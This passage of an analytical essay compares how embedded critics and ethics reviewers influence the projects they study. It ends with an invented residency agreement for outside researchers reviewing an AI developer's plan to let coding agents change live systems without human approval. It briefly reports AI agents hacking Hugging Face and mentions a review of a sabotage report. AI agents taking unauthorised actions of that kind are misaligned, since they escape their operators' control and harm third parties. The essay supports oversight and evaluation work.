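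A funder can also require ethics work without funding it in time. The funding calls for two large, federally funded US consortia on AI in medicine required an ethics component. People who worked there recalled that one team went a year without the budget to seat its community advisory council, and data collection had begun by then.

The disputes at Google and Meta showed that a protected salary helps a critic survive a conflict with the host, though none of these cases suggests that it makes her more likely to win.

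A critic's influence depends partly on who sets the questions. In HEIRS and in Meta's election study, the host ruled out the largest question before the critics started.

Critics who chose their own questions often got no answer. Rabinow's group asked whether synthetic biology contributed to a good life, and the biologists continued their work without answering. The 1997 reorganization of the genome ethics program is a better test. Karabin and colleagues say it arguably gave the program more power over its research agenda, because the interests of a single genome leader no longer directed it. But the reorganization also took away the program's role in policy, which had been its main way of getting anyone to act on its answers.

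### Decisions that wait and authorities outside the host

The SPICE panel and the Stanford review are the only cases in the table where a decision had to wait for the critics, and the only ones where critics delayed a project or attached conditions to it. The overlap is partly true by definition, since a body that can delay funding can influence whether a project starts. A more useful question is when such a body will use its power.

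Two kinds of reviewer assessed SPICE's balloon test. The university ethics committees approved it, while the research councils' panel, whose criteria covered the test's purpose, set conditions. Both had a formal role in approving the work, so their decisions probably differed because of the questions they were supposed to ask.

A checkpoint is weak if the reviewers answer to the people who want the project to go ahead. The review board at Roswell Park also had authority, but days after the head of the funding agency spoke to the board's chair, the board decided not to seek new consent from the Buffalo donors.

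The Stanford survey suggests that a checkpoint can also influence a project when the panel asks for nothing more. Of the 20 respondents in that position, 11 said the process had influenced their design. Much of that influence may have come from writing down the risks, knowing that the funding depended on it.

Neither checkpoint has issued a refusal that caused a major loss. SPICE lost a test that one supporter considered optional, and Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year. A company about to release a profitable model would have a much stronger reason to get around the rule.

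An outside authority can supply some of the force that embedded programs lack. The genome project's consent form allows an unusually close comparison between objections with and without that backing. Federal officials with a binding rule got the clause on profits removed, while Olson's protest about the 10 percent promise changed nothing. The clause on profits was also much easier to give up, so the officials' authority does not explain the whole difference.

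A reporting line to an outside authority helps a critic only if she can use it herself and the authority has both the power and the wish to act on her behalf. At Cornell, annual reports to the National Science Foundation reduced Viseu's work mainly to a database she had not wanted to maintain. At SynBERC, the same foundation called for new leadership of Rabinow's group.

Dolan and colleagues conclude that agencies outside the NIH should make national science policy. They say that few of the bodies that took over the working group's policy role were truly independent of the NIH's priorities. They also want funders to decide who is responsible for turning ethics research into policy, and doubt that academics should always have to do it.

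### Freedom to publish

Critics who have the right to publish can inform the public without any other formal power, as long as they know something worth publishing. Meta's academics used this right to contradict Clegg, and METR used it to correct Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up research.

The effect on the host is less certain. METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise a report but not its models. Rabinow went to a newspaper only after resigning, when he could no longer follow up inside SynBERC.

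Formal rights also don't determine how much the public learns. Anthropic removed more from the study it could only redact than from the review it could have vetoed, so what the critic knows can matter more to the host than the wording of the host's right to object.

### An agreed job and usefulness to the host

STIR provides the best evidence for a clear, agreed method. Fisher recorded changes in practice only in laboratories that used the decision protocol. The visitors had no power over the laboratories, did not control their money and could not appeal to an outside authority. Of the seven features, this one therefore has the strongest evidence of working without formal power, although the hosts still had to agree to take part.

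Other experience supports this. *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, a toolbox for research on health AI, recommends that embedded researchers attend regular team meetings, work in the same place as the developers where possible, and learn enough technical detail to spot problems as they arise. In the two US consortia on medical AI, by contrast, the funder asked for "ethically sourced" data without making clear what that meant. Ethicists held office hours, but people mostly came with technical questions.

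Yet the ethics researchers in HEIRS had a very clear job description, and its clarity confined them. An agreed job description makes small changes more likely, but it can also make larger ones impossible if the host writes it.

Similarly, embedded researchers can be useful to their host without changing its main conclusions. Laboratories in STIR gained new ideas and faster procedures, and one scientist thought such collaboration could be part of "each and every Ph.D. project". The weaknesses that Rein found at Anthropic were new to the company, but METR reported that none severely undermined the major claims in the company's safety report, so Anthropic could fix them without changing its main conclusions.

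Usefulness is also hard to separate from success, because hosts tend to call a finding useful when they have already decided to accept it. Viseu's suggestion about the training videos served the facility's own aims, but the facility did not adopt it. The SPICE panel was of little use to engineers who wanted to fly a balloon, but they had to wait for it anyway. Being useful helps a critic get invited back, but it doesn't ensure that the host will listen, and a critic who can delay funding can have influence without being useful.

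### Whether closeness costs critical force

Being close to the people they examine affects what critics say. METR acknowledges that its relationships with companies influenced how hard it resisted redactions. Fisher's visitors left every decision to their hosts, and Stavrianakis, acting as a mirror, did not press Giovanni about selling an antibiotic for acne.

Some of the harshest judgments came from critics who had been close to the work they were judging. The ethics researchers in GeneScreen called themselves tolerated guests. METR's sharpest criticism of Anthropic depended on access to the company's private estimate.

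Distance also has drawbacks. Working in separate centers gave the nanotechnology social scientists more freedom, but it also meant they heard about new developments too late. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face. They were not there long enough to grow attached to their hosts, but they also had to rely on OpenAI to find the right data.

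On this evidence, the terms of a researcher's placement matter more than their distance from the host. Viseu and METR's staff both worked inside their hosts, but Viseu depended on the facility for her salary and waited eight years to publish. METR's staff had an employer other than their host and published within days of finishing their study of research speed.

However, terms cannot control a critic's tact. A problem that she raises only in private leaves no public trace, so published work will tend to understate the drawbacks of closeness.

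### What the cases cannot separate

Seven features, each either present or absent, allow 128 combinations. Fifteen rows are too few to distinguish between them, especially since the features tend to occur together. The SPICE panel, for example, could withhold a payment, had a funder outside the research team, and used criteria that covered the purpose of the test. Removing any one of these might have left the panel powerless, but nobody has tested this.

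A host's willingness could also explain both the terms and the results. An organization that already wants to hear criticism will offer better access, agree to a clear role and then act on what it hears. Interviewees in the medical AI consortia thought the project leader's commitment made a great difference, and a contract cannot create that commitment.

The selection of cases adds another bias. People write about expensive programs and bitter quarrels, so an ethicist who quietly persuaded researchers to drop a bad idea may have left no record. Most of the judgments of success also came from participants.

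Recent reviews share many of these problems. A 2024 review mapped 229 evaluations of embedded researchers in settings that included hospitals, schools and factories. Only two were randomized trials, and 105 described the work or reflected on it. The review excluded placements in which the host could not influence the researcher's work, so it cannot show how a fully independent critic would fare. Most of the researchers were there to do research or help the host use it, not to object to the host's work.

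Work on integrated ethics often makes closeness part of the definition. Fisher and colleagues count a collaboration as integrative only if it involves close contact with technical experts and is meant to transform those experts' practice. Their framework, which compares collaborations by form, methods and goals, is good for sorting kinds of close work but cannot show whether a more distant critic would have done better.

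*A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a 2026 article on assistive technology, describes having an ethicist or ethics team within the development team as a new "ideal standard". It cites as one example the Center for Neurotechnology, which had a dedicated ethics team for ten years. A long stay does not guarantee a good outcome, since the genome working group lasted about eight years and ended badly.

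The review of industry studies by Deng and colleagues agrees more directly with these cases. It describes ethics jobs that are established but have low priority, which fits the limits of an agreed job without authority.

### A specimen residency agreement

The following agreement is invented. Northgate, an AI developer, wants to let its coding agents change its live systems without a person approving each change. It invites two researchers from a nonprofit, the Institute, to spend 12 weeks examining the plan.

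1. *The Institute pays the residents. Northgate supplies free computing, which the Institute discloses. No payment or later contract depends on the findings.* This clause protects the critics' money. METR works on similar terms, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies either. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, is less strict. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether they did.

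2. *The Institute chooses the questions. Northgate may refuse one only for legal, privacy or security reasons, in writing, and the Institute may publish the fact that it refused.* The residents can therefore ask whether the agents should have these permissions at all, as well as whether the monitoring works. "Security" could become as broad an exception as Meta's "practical reasons", which is why the Institute needs the right to report a refusal.

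3. *Northgate lists the relevant data it holds, gives the residents the agents with and without their safeguards, and reports any change to the system during the stay.* Meta's academics had no right to either the list or the reports of changes. SecureBio asks for models without safety filters and discloses which versions it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report, and the Institute should do the same.

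4. *The residents attend the agent team's weekly meeting. For each problem, a resident and an engineer write down the pending decision, the options, the response and the date.* The job and method come from STIR, with dates added so that outsiders can later check what changed. This is probably the most useful clause for Northgate, since it gets free expert help with its monitoring. The danger is that small repairs will fill all 12 weeks, so the residents should reserve time for the question of whether to go ahead.

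5. *Northgate will not widen the agents' permissions until its chief executive has answered the residents' findings in writing. The residents must deliver them by week ten, and she must answer within two weeks.* This clause makes a decision wait on the critics, and the deadlines prevent an endless delay of the kind that finished the SPICE test. The residents have no veto, because the chief executive can give a poor answer and proceed. But she has to give a reason under her own name, and Northgate's lawyers would probably fight this clause hardest.

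6. *The residents write the public report. Northgate sees it ten days early and may remove only information in categories agreed in advance. An outside reader with access to the full text settles disputes.* SecureBio already denies developers the right to redact results in order to hide unfavorable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR published a similar statement with its review of four developers. The outside reader would also help with evidence that a company never put in its report. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which its report relied. In METR (2026), an earlier review of the company's sabotage report, they did cover the redactions.

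7. *The residents may discuss confidential material with four named colleagues at the Institute.* METR (2026), in *How We Protect Confidential Information*, describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules protect the host but leave a resident with few people who can tell her that she is being too harsh or too kind. Four colleagues would give her a second opinion without spreading the secrets widely.

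8. *If Northgate breaks the fifth clause or ends the residency early, the Institute may say so publicly and inform a named government body. Only the Institute may replace a resident.* This provides a line outside the host and rules out the silent exit that METR allowed the four developers. The government body might have no legal power to intervene, but it could at least ask questions. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, so evaluators and officials have working contacts. The last sentence is there because of what happened to Rabinow.

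9. *The residents return after three months to check the repairs, or sooner if the agents cause a serious incident.* The return visit means that nobody has to take Northgate's word for the repairs. For incidents, the two sides could adapt a proposal that METR published in July 2026, which outlines what outside investigators should find out, what access they might need and how they should share the results. The residents could also compare the chief executive's written answers with what the agents had done since.
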